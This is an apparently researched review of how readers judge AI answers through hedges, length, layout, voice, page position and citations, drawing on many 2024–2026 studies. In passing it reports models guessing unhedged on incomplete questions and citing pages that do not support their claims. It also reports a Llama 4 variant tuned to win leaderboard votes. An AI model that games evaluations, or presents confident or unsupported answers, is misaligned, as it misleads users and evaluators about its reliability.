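*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hedging in a model's answer is a sign that the answer is wrong. The study put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super). The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers but did not mention confidence, so any hedging was unprompted, as it would be in an ordinary chat. Two raters marked an answer as hedged if it contained a phrase such as "I think" or "might", but did not count milder words such as "likely" and "generally".

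About three quarters of the wrong answers (75.3%) had no hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedges were more common in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%), but they only weakly distinguished the two, with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

Each question also had a version with a crucial detail missing. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 34% of the time and otherwise guessed, which training and testing tend to reward. They got 52% of the guesses wrong and hedged 27% of those wrong guesses, compared with 22% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be chance. Only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions pointed out the missing detail or stated an assumption. A patient who asks whether "it" is safe with blood-pressure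 tablets could likewise get an unhedged answer about the wrong drug.

A hedge's effect on the chance of error depends on a likelihood ratio, like the one Goldman used for testimony:

odds of error after seeing a hedge = odds of error before × P(hedge, given wrong) / P(hedge, given right)

The figures from Sadi and colleagues give a ratio of 0.247 / 0.111, or about 2.2, for an answer with a hedge and 0.753 / 0.889, or about 0.85, for an answer without one. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, the odds of error are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. A hedge multiplies these odds by 2.2 and raises the chance of error to 10.5%. The absence of a hedge lowers it to 4.3%. For 10,000 answers, the numbers would be as follows.

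| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 124 | 1,055 | 1,179 | 10.5% |
| Not hedged | 376 | 8,445 | 8,821 | 4.3% |
| All answers | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 5% |

About nine in ten of this system's hedged answers are right. A user who rejected them all would avoid 124 wrong answers but lose 1,055 right ones, which would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 8.5 times as much damage as rejecting a right one. It makes more sense to treat a hedge as a reason to check. But a user who checked all 1,179 hedged answers would still miss the 376 errors, out of 500, that had no hedge, so the lack of a hedge is almost no reassurance.

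These ratios are rough. On the complete questions alone, models hedged 22.3% of their wrong answers and 8.2% of their right ones. That ratio is 2.7, so a hedge would raise the chance of error from 5% to 12.5%. Only 28 of the 142 questions were clinical. The models also got 39% of the complete questions wrong, far more than the 5% in the example, partly because some of these questions referred to answer options the models had not seen.

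The ratios could be higher or lower for stronger models. A stronger model might hedge fewer of its right answers, which would make a hedge a more reliable sign of error. Or its few remaining errors might be ones that nothing in its training had marked as doubtful, and it would word them as confidently as its right answers.

### Hedging in stronger models

*MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) looked for the same link in stronger commercial models. Radau, a medical physicist, wrote or collected 1,365 questions about MRI physics and the operation of GE scanners, and put them to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. All four scored above 93% when the questions were multiple-choice. Without the options, the three commercial models got 58% to 61% right, and Llama got 37%. Across all 5,460 free-text answers, Radau found no reliable relationship between hedging words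 such as "maybe" and errors.

The models correctly answered between 14% and 30% of the questions about operating GE scanners, so there were many errors that hedges could have marked. In one answer, Sonnet 4.6 confidently divided a set of image faults into three kinds, but the manual classifies them differently.

One limit of the study is that another language model, Grok, graded the answers, though it agreed with a human grader on about 90% of a sample. The questions were also for people who run scanners, not patients, and the developers have since released newer models. Still, the study provides no evidence that stronger models hedge in better places.

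*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports more encouraging figures for models that gave part of their answer in an "as far as I know" voice. A Qwen model was right 80% of the time when it wrote that it was confident or certain, 42% when it wrote "I believe" or "likely", and 28% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly". For a Llama model, the figures were 71%, 51% and 30%. These words can clearly carry information, but the Qwen model used none of them in 67% of its answers, and those answers were right 59% of the time. If unmarked answers are ranked just below "confident" ones, the published counts give an AUC of about 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama.

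### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond to hedges of different quality, using a puzzle unrelated to medicine. A person sees a target pattern of four pieces and describes it to an AI, which has to place the right pieces from a set of 24, many of which look alike. The person can't see the AI's board and learns what it has done only from its messages. Like a patient with a medical answer, the person must decide from the text whether to accept what the AI has done.

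The 210 participants, all in the UK, saw recorded games played by GPT-4.1. They judged whether the AI had placed the intended piece and chose whether to accept the move or intervene. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Everyone saw the same moves, but each participant saw only one of five versions of the display.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
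|---|---|---|
| The AI's original messages | 79% | 78% |
| Messages with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Descriptions, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Descriptions, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original messages, with a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because they could compare it with the request. It made wrong moves seem less likely to be correct, even though the AI sounded no less confident.

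In the third version, the researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of wrong moves fell by another 21 points, while acceptance of right ones fell by only 5, a drop that could be due to chance. People then judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board. But no real system could place hedges this way, because that would require a way to tell which of its answers were wrong.

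The fourth version added hedges by a method that a real system could use. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its probabilities were widely spread. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. With a hedge, 49% of people accepted those right moves, compared with 87% without one. Acceptance of the 29 wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, a smaller drop that could be due to chance. Acceptance of the wrong moves left without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%. This rise is small, and the researchers did not report a statistical test of it, but it fits the worry that people may take a missing hedge as a sign that an answer is sound.

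These hedges were poor because they were based on poor estimates of uncertainty. On the moves in the study, GPT-4.1's stated probabilities were no better than guessing (AUC 0.50), though they reached 0.65 across all the recorded games. A further test with GPT-4.1 and two newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, suggests one cause. When the researchers filled the board with look-alike pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' uncertainty barely changed. The models often moved most of the probability to a single wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones. A model that mixed up two drugs with similar names could be just as confident, and a hedge based on its uncertainty would then fail to warn the patient.

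The experiment therefore compares perfect hedges with nearly useless ones, and most real systems probably fall in between. In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, internal confidence with an AUC of about 0.75 raised readers' AUC to between 0.65 and 0.69. Wording, a percentage or a coloured bar beside the answer can't convey more information about whether the answer is right than the model's confidence contains.

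Badly placed hedges would also do more harm in a more accurate system. In the puzzle, nearly two thirds of the moves were wrong, so making people more suspicious in general had some benefit. When 95% of answers are right, most badly placed hedges will be attached to right answers, which people will then rely on too little.

Current models seldom hedge in this task. Given the same turns, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced general hedges in fewer than 1% of responses. With images of the board, GPT-5 responded with a question about which piece the person meant on 17% of turns, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Such a question can be more useful than a hedge because the person's answer can remove the doubt.

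### What "likely" means

Even a well-placed hedge may mislead readers if it means something different to them than it does in the model's answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared the two meanings. From earlier psychological studies, they collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, averaging 336 ratings per phrase. They then had the older model GPT-4o answer science questions using phrases from a list, and calculated the score for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right.

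| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

People use "very likely" to express much more confidence than "I think", but GPT-4o's answers were more reliable when they contained "I think". A reader who relied on the usual meanings would therefore have put more trust in the less reliable answers. The order of the phrases is better evidence than their exact scores. All the GPT-4o scores Duan and colleagues list in this comparison are multiples of 1/31, which suggests that they are ranks spread between 0 and 1 rather than probabilities. If so, the zero for "likely" means that it was the least reliable phrase, not that every answer containing it was wrong.

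The mismatch is partial. Duan and colleagues tried eight combinations of model and question set, and in seven of them, reading the phrases with their human meanings predicted errors better than guessing. The exception was GPT-4o on school arithmetic problems, where its more confident phrases tended to accompany its worse answers (AUC 0.41). Giving each phrase a score fitted to the model raised the AUC to around 0.6.

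A reader could learn what a particular model's hedges mean, as a patient learns that a certain doctor's "might" is serious, if the model used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models do. They put 11 sets of questions to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked the models to hedge where they were uncertain. To measure a model's internal confidence in a statement, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the statement. They then averaged this confidence over all the statements containing a given phrase.

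The averages transferred fairly well to new questions of the same kind. For GPT-5, the average for a phrase differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.11 on a typical statement. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different set of questions, the gap grew to 0.26. A user who had learned how much confidence "probably" indicates in GPT-5's trivia answers could therefore badly misjudge the model's confidence on medicine. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap grew less, from 0.08 to 0.12, but its phrases also differed less in confidence, so a reader could learn less from its choice of phrase.

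Most models kept their phrases in roughly the same order from one set of questions to another, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged statements. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged statements, the agreement in order fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Readers of such models should pay more attention to whether there is a hedge than to which one it is. However, these figures describe internal confidence, and a model can be consistently confident in a wrong answer.

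In medical answers, "likely" often describes the patient's chances rather than the model's doubt. "Your cough will probably clear up without antibiotics" may correctly state the odds, and a well-informed doctor might say it with complete confidence. A reader who treats "probably" as a hedge would then trust a correct answer less because it states the odds. A model can also say with no sign of doubt that a side effect is "unlikely" and be wrong about the odds.

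AI models do not reliably choose the right words for probabilities, even when they are given the numbers. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated predictions on six subjects, including cancer and severe allergic reactions to drugs. The models had to choose the best of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", to describe the probability. They usually chose the same phrase when they were given the same prediction again, but their choices did not reliably follow the size of the probabilities, and changing only the subject could affect how well they did. They were even worse at describing how certain a prediction was.

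The scoring was fairly strict, since it penalised a model for never using some of the phrases as well as for using them in the wrong order. Most of the nine models were also small, although GPT-5.4 was among them. When the researchers gave the models the probability instead of having them work it out from the simulated predictions, the topic affected the results less, but the problems with word choice remained. A patient who reads that a reaction to a drug is "unlikely" therefore can't tell what probability the word represents, and is better off asking the model for the figure and where it comes from.

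## Length, layout, voice and position on the page

Readers can see how long an answer is, and whether it has headings and bullet points, before reading it. Much of the evidence on how these features sway people comes from public leaderboards, which rank models by preference votes. On the website Arena (2026), a visitor asks a question, gets answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. By 22 November 2026, the site's text leaderboard covered 427 models and drew on 9.2 million votes. Each vote records only which answer the visitor liked, and nobody checks whether the answers are correct, but someone looking for the best AI to ask about numb fingers could easily mistake the leaderboard for a ranking by accuracy.

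### How votes become scores

A simple win rate would flatter a model that happened to face weak opponents. Leaderboards therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

Here β_A and β_B are the scores of models A and B, and the operators choose the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With equal scores, each model wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Operators usually rescale the scores so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

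On that scale, the gaps at the top are small. The leader in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points, 7 more than the model in second place, so voters should prefer its answer about 51% of the time. Against the model in 15th place, 34 points behind, voters should prefer it about 55% of the time. Arena now publishes the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, which makes it harder to read too much into such gaps.

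Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to the formula in August 2024, a method they call style control:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

The four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each γ measures how strongly that feature sways voters, and the researchers estimate it from the same votes as the scores. They divide each difference by the total for both answers:

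z = (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

An answer of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts as much longer than one of 20 (z = 0.33), but an answer of 520 tokens counts as only slightly longer than one of 500 (z = 0.02).

Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes answers three times as long, so that z₁ is 0.5. If γ₁ were 0.8, the longer answers would win 60% of the votes. Under the plain formula, the wordier model would lead by about 70 points, twice the gap between first and 15th place in November 2026. Style control would attribute that lead to length.

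### How the rankings move

Length had by far the largest effect of the four features in the 2024 analysis. When Li and colleagues controlled for style, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) ranks newer models on a leaderboard whose voters compare answers during their own conversations. Voters can choose an answer or call a tie. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The table shows how some of the 13 models ranked in September 2025 before and after the adjustments. Models share a rank if the votes can't separate them.

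| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Length, formatting and loading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Both Gemini models tended to write long answers, and both dropped in the ranking when Scale AI adjusted for length. OpenAI's o3, which easily beat GPT-4o on HealthBench, often answered in plain text without headings or bold type. It rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone, so it had been losing votes for a reason unrelated to its medical knowledge.

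Voters also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate the wait with more careful thought. A wait can be caused by a slow server, but models also sometimes take extra time to reason. The versions of Claude that did so won more votes on hard questions, though not reliably on easy ones.

Tone matters too. In a 2025 analysis, Arena found that very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell in the ranking when Arena controlled for tone and emojis as well as layout. Arena had already described this version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user who chose Llama 4 for its rank might have got a different model from the one that was ranked.

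Developers can also move up the ranking by testing several versions in private and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates this practice. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average, which is more than the lead Gemini 4 Carbon held. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if it first tested the model anonymously, and the mark stays until enough new votes come in after release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

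In May 2026, Arena reported that voters favoured the answer on the left side of the screen in comparisons arising from ordinary chats, and it added a term to the formula to remove the advantage. An answer's position doesn't affect its accuracy, so this preference only adds error to the votes.

### When clinicians vote

Most people who vote on medical answers can't check them. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a leaderboard for clinicians, who entered their own questions and compared answers from 12 models. Between March and November 2025, 357 clinicians cast 1,571 votes. Controlling for style changed the ranking much less here. Scores with and without the control correlated at 0.96, although Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first place to third.

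The answers clinicians preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the others. After the researchers accounted for formatting and for which models had written the answers, length had no clear effect, though bold text and lists still had a detectable one. The study shows that length did little to determine this ranking, but its estimate for length was too imprecise to show that clinicians ignore it.

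Clinicians gave reasons for 153 of their votes, mentioning depth and detail in about a third and accuracy in about a fifth. They may have cared about accuracy at least as much, because a clinician comparing two correct answers would have to choose on some other ground. Wu and colleagues did not check which answers were correct, so nobody knows how often the clinicians voted for a wrong one.

### Do longer and tidier answers tend to be right?

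Style control shows how strongly people use length and layout as cues, but not how valid these cues are. Li and colleagues warn that longer answers may also be better in substance, for instance because they include the reasoning behind a conclusion. If so, removing the effect of length would also remove some real quality. The adjusted score still measures what voters like. Arena has had separate rankings for medicine and for the sciences since November 2025, but these are also based on votes.

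A longer answer may be more likely to include the fact the reader needs, and also more likely to contain a mistake. A reply to the man with the numb fingers that covers five possible causes is more likely to mention a stroke than a reply that covers one, but it also contains more statements that could be wrong. If each statement had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 10 statements would be free of errors 90% of the time, and one with 40 statements only 67% of the time.

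Developers can also change how much a model writes without changing its knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues did this, and the longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Developers can add headings and bullet points just as easily. The differences a user sees between a wordy system and a terse one may therefore reflect the developers' preferences more than the accuracy of either system.

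### Fluency and technical detail in research summaries

A reader who looks past the layout may still judge an answer by its prose. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) studied how 69 readers judged summaries of machine-learning papers. All the readers had some training in the field, and about four in five had a doctorate or the equivalent, so they were not lay users. But they saw only the summaries, so they had to judge the research without being able to check it.

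Each paper had three summaries: the original abstract, that abstract edited by Llama 3.1 8B (a small model from 2024), and a new abstract Llama wrote from the full text. The researchers told some readers who had written each summary and asked the others to guess. Of the 98 guesses, 35 were right, about as many as expected by chance. Readers correctly identified only 3 of the 33 summaries Llama had written by itself and thought 20 were written entirely by humans.

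Their comments show why. One reader attributed a machine-written summary to "a well educated researcher" because its prose was clear. Another blamed a language model for complicated phrases that a person had written. Some readers took grammatical mistakes as a sign of a human author, and others took them as a sign of poor quality. Some valued technical detail as evidence of substance, while others complained that it hid a lack of results. When readers had to guess the author, some also treated a logical flow as a reason to believe the research.

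If the same feature raises one reader's trust and lowers another's, at least one of them is using it wrongly. Readers who knew who wrote each summary paid more attention to whether it gave figures to support its claims. That is a better way to judge a summary, though the figures can also be wrong.

When readers saw all three versions together, they chose the edited one 45% of the time and each of the others a little over a quarter of the time. The preference came mainly from readers who knew how each version had been written. They chose the edited version 55% of the time, so the idea of a human author with a machine editor may have appealed to them as much as the text did. The study measured what readers thought of the summaries but not how accurate the summaries were. It cites Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that language models' summaries of research tend to exaggerate and overgeneralise.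 Readers can't tell from fluent prose whether a finding is overstated, and an overstated finding can be easier to read than one with all its qualifications.

### The top of the search page

Many people see AI answers without opening a chatbot, because search engines place AI summaries above their results. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested how these summaries affected 2,004 US adults in April 2025. Each participant saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral.

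Some participants also saw a summary of about 100 words by GPT-4o, at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had told the model to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The summary added no information, because GPT-4o used only the headlines and snippets on the page.

The summaries still changed people's attitudes. On a six-point scale, people who read a summary of benefits were 0.38 points more favourable than people who saw no summary, and those who read a summary of harms were 0.40 points less favourable. Both effects are modest, about a quarter of the typical spread between people. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

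Where a summary appeared on the page mattered less than whether it appeared at all. A summary of harms shifted attitudes 0.26 points more when it was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. For summaries of benefits, the difference was 0.15 points, which could be due to chance. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions or support for policies.

Participants did not trust the summary more or find it more useful when it was at the top, so a survey asking how much they trusted AI summaries would not have detected the effect of placement. People may not notice that a text's position has influenced them, and then they can't correct for it.

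Position would be a valid cue if search engines put only their most reliable summaries at the top. If an engine puts every summary there, position can't help anyone tell right ones from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.5). The experiment was also limited because participants could not click on any result. In a real search, some people would have opened a page that contradicted the summary, while others would have read only the summary.

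### Human-like and machine-like voices

Spoken answers have a voice instead of a layout. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people in an online experiment to diagnose eight fictional patients. Participants read each patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation in German, supposedly from an AI, and chose again.

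Participants heard the recommendation in a warm, expressive voice with audible breaths and the occasional "ähm" for half of the cases, and in a flat, low-pitched voice for the other half. The script for each diagnosis was otherwise the same. Participants rated the human-like voice as more natural, pleasant and trustworthy, but no more competent.

Voice made no detectable difference to what people did. They changed their diagnosis in 46% of the cases where the AI contradicted them and in 1% of those where it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by about one point, while disagreement hardly changed it on average. The results rule out a large effect of voice on confidence, but they are much less precise for changes of diagnosis, so the researchers could have missed a real difference there. Participants also found both voices fairly artificial, and a more humanlike voice might have had more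 influence.

In one experiment, placing the summary at the top changed people's attitudes even though they didn't trust it more. In the other, a human-like voice raised trust but had no effect on decisions. Trust ratings are therefore a poor guide to which features of an AI system influence its users.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not count any diagnosis as correct, so their results can't show whether people were right to switch. The same voice can read out right and wrong diagnoses, so it doesn't help people tell them apart.

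### When clear layout helps

A feature can help people use an answer even if it doesn't help them judge whether the answer is right. If the man with the numb fingers should go to an emergency department, a reply with that advice in bold in its first line is more useful to him than an equally accurate reply with the advice in its sixth paragraph, which he may not reach. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people remembered and learned more from summaries than from full texts. Several readers in the study by Akpinar and colleagues said that a model's editing had made a difficult abstract easier to follow. Voters who prefer a well-organised answer may simply find it easier to use.

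Whether a clearer layout does more good than harm depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose 100 people each ask it a question and 90 get the right advice. If 70% find and follow the main advice in a plain block of text, 63 people act on right advice and 7 on wrong advice. If a clearer layout raises that share to 90%, 81 people act on right advice and 9 on wrong advice. Eighteen more people benefit and two more are harmed, which is worthwhile unless the wrong advice is far more dangerous than the right advice is helpful. If the system were right only half the time, the same layout would lead ten more people to act on right advice and ten more on wrong advice.

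## Citations and links

Many AI answers include citations, usually small numbers or links to web pages after a sentence. A system with web search finds pages and gives their text to a language model, which uses it to write the answer. A model without search can also produce references, but it writes them without looking them up, so some may not exist. Unlike an answer's length, layout or voice, a citation can give readers a page to compare with the answer. How much this helps depends on whether they look at the page and what it contains.

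### Real, random and missing citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affected trust among 303 people in March 2024. Each participant typed in ten questions on any subject, and GPT-4 answered in no more than three sentences. Participants saw no citations, one citation or five. For some, the links came from a web search for the text of the answer. For others, the researchers picked links at random from those found for other people's questions, so the links could be unrelated to the answer.

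Participants' trust in answers averaged 7.73 on a ten-point scale with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance, so having a citation seems to matter more than having several. Random citations lowered trust by 0.27 points compared with matching ones, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics.

Ding and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that even random citations raise trust. In the adjusted analysis, adding citations raised trust by 0.39 points and using random ones lowered it by 0.27, so answers with random citations scored about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. A gap that small could easily be chance, especially as the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

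Li and Aral (2025) provide better evidence from a much larger experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed 4,927 US adults search results for nine questions, using text from Google's AI Overviews. They gave some participants reference links with the AI answers and varied whether the links were accurate or invalid (for example, invented or broken). On average, links increased both trust and willingness to share the answer, with no detectable difference between valid and invalid links. The increase was larger among people without a college degree.

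Links raised trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, but had no statistically significant effect on answers about adult vaccines, universal healthcare or climate change. Links may still have a modest effect on trust in health answers, because results for one question are less precise than an average over nine. One benefit of links was that participants who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the results.

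People also tend to vote for answers with more citations. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 preference votes between March and May 2025, from a part of the Arena website where the models could search the web. They then added citations to the Bradley–Terry formula, much as style control adds length, to estimate how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning votes.

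For about 800 of the conversations, a language model compared each cited page with the statement that cited it. Voters seemed to favour citations that supported the statement (weight 0.285) and irrelevant ones (0.273) almost equally. Citations that contradicted the statement had no clear effect.

The analysis is correlational, so it can't show that the citations caused people to vote for an answer. An answer with more cited statements probably contains more information, and a statement with an irrelevant citation may still be true and useful. Voters may have liked the statements and ignored the links. The questions also ranged widely, from market analysis to health. Still, if voters had been opening the links and penalizing irrelevant ones, the two weights should have differed. Developers who train models on such votes would then have more reason to make the citations relevant.

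### How often people check

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants could move the mouse over a citation to see where it led. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Most participants who saw citations never checked one. Those who saw five citations were more likely to check at least one (59 of 101) than those who saw a single citation (24 of 96).

Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this account, people check because they already doubt the answer. Alternatively, checking may have lowered their trust because the web address looked wrong. The ratings can't establish which explanation is right, but people who had checked a random citation showed no detectable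 loss of trust in later answers. They saw only an address, so they may not have noticed that it didn't match the answer, or they may have noticed without holding it against the system.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, found a similar reluctance with newer systems. They asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, as they stood in July 2025. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking on them (about 12%). The students still gave most systems average satisfaction scores above 4 out of 5.

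Twelve students are too few for precise estimates, and a person can read a reference without moving the mouse over it. The students were told to judge accuracy, which should have encouraged checking. But they had little at stake when they asked why leaves change colour, and someone with a new lump might be more careful.

Leaving links unopened can be reasonable. ChatGPT supplied an average of 9.5 references per answer in this study, so a reader who spent two minutes on each would need 19 minutes to check one answer. Most people use an AI to avoid that work. Some are also reassured just by knowing they could check. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* is based on interviews with doctors in the United States and the Netherlands. One Dutch doctor said he used the AI search engine Perplexity because it let him see its sources. Checking references gave the doctors a sense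 of security about the answers.

### Doctors who read the cited passages

Medical training does not seem to be enough to stop citations from misleading people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers questions using the open-weight model Llama 4 Scout, and cites the passages it used. They tested it on 46 doctors working in dermatology, 43 of whom had finished their specialist training.

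Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, the doctor saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer, and then kept or changed the original choice. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

How they responded when they disagreed with the system depended heavily on what they thought of its citations.

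| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Unless the source or the answer key was wrong, the cited passages must have looked more conclusive than they were, which can happen when a passage covers the right disease and drug but doesn't settle the question.

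The evidence for this effect is limited. Only 48 decisions involved a doctor who was right and a system that was wrong, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. The doctors judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have read the passages more generously. No group saw the answers without citations, so the study can't show whether removing the citations would have prevented the 15 errors. It does show that these doctors often accepted a wrong answer that seemed well supported, even though they knew the field and had read the passages.

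### Do citations go with right answers?

Citations may be a sign that a system has searched, and searching can make answers more accurate. Chanda and colleagues tested five models with and without CORA's search. On multiple-choice questions, search raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, the weakest model, from 76.9% to 85.5%, but raised GPT-5's only from 92.7% to 93.0%. On cases published after the models' training, Gemma 3's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 60.2% and GPT-5's from 77.1% to 80.5%. These figures cover only the questions, fewer than half, for which CORA rated the material it found as sufficient.

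Search helps most when a model is weak or the subject is new. But if a system puts citations on every answer, their presence can't help a user tell wrong answers from right ones (an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance), so someone has to read the cited pages.

The doctors' judgements show how much readers can gain by reading the citations. Three doctors rated the citations for each of 192 questions, and an answer counted as supported if at least two of them found a supporting citation. The published percentages imply the following counts for CORA's own answers.

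| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supporting citation | 143 | 11 | 154 | 93% |
| No supporting citation | 25 | 13 | 38 | 66% |
| All answers | 168 | 24 | 192 | 88% |

The AUC is (143 × 13 + ½ × (143 × 11 + 25 × 13)) / (168 × 24), or about 0.70. Hedges reached only 0.56 in the study by Sadi and colleagues, though with different models and questions. Support from a source is a fairly good cue, but 11 of the 24 wrong answers also had a source that supported them. It also took several doctors to judge support this well, and the system had highlighted the relevant sentences for them. A lay reader on an ordinary web page may do worse.

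### Working links, relevant pages and supported claims

A reader can see in a second whether a link works, and almost as quickly whether the page is about the right subject. Finding out whether the page contains the claim can take several minutes. The quick checks would be enough if they usually gave the same result as the slow one.

In early tests, AI models often cited sources that did not fully support their medical answers. For *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 medical questions to seven models that developers have since replaced. They used an automated checker, SourceCheckup, to make 58,000 comparisons between statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual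 statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. Doctors' independent assessments backed up the automated results.

The last two figures suggest that unsupported statements are concentrated in some answers. If each statement had a 70% chance of being supported, regardless of the others, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time. Just over half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, so unless its answers were very short, some of the others must have contained many unsupported statements.

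In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured all three properties in newer models. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on 130 research questions, which were not specifically medical. A program tried each link, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. These were the results for some of the commercial models.

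| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
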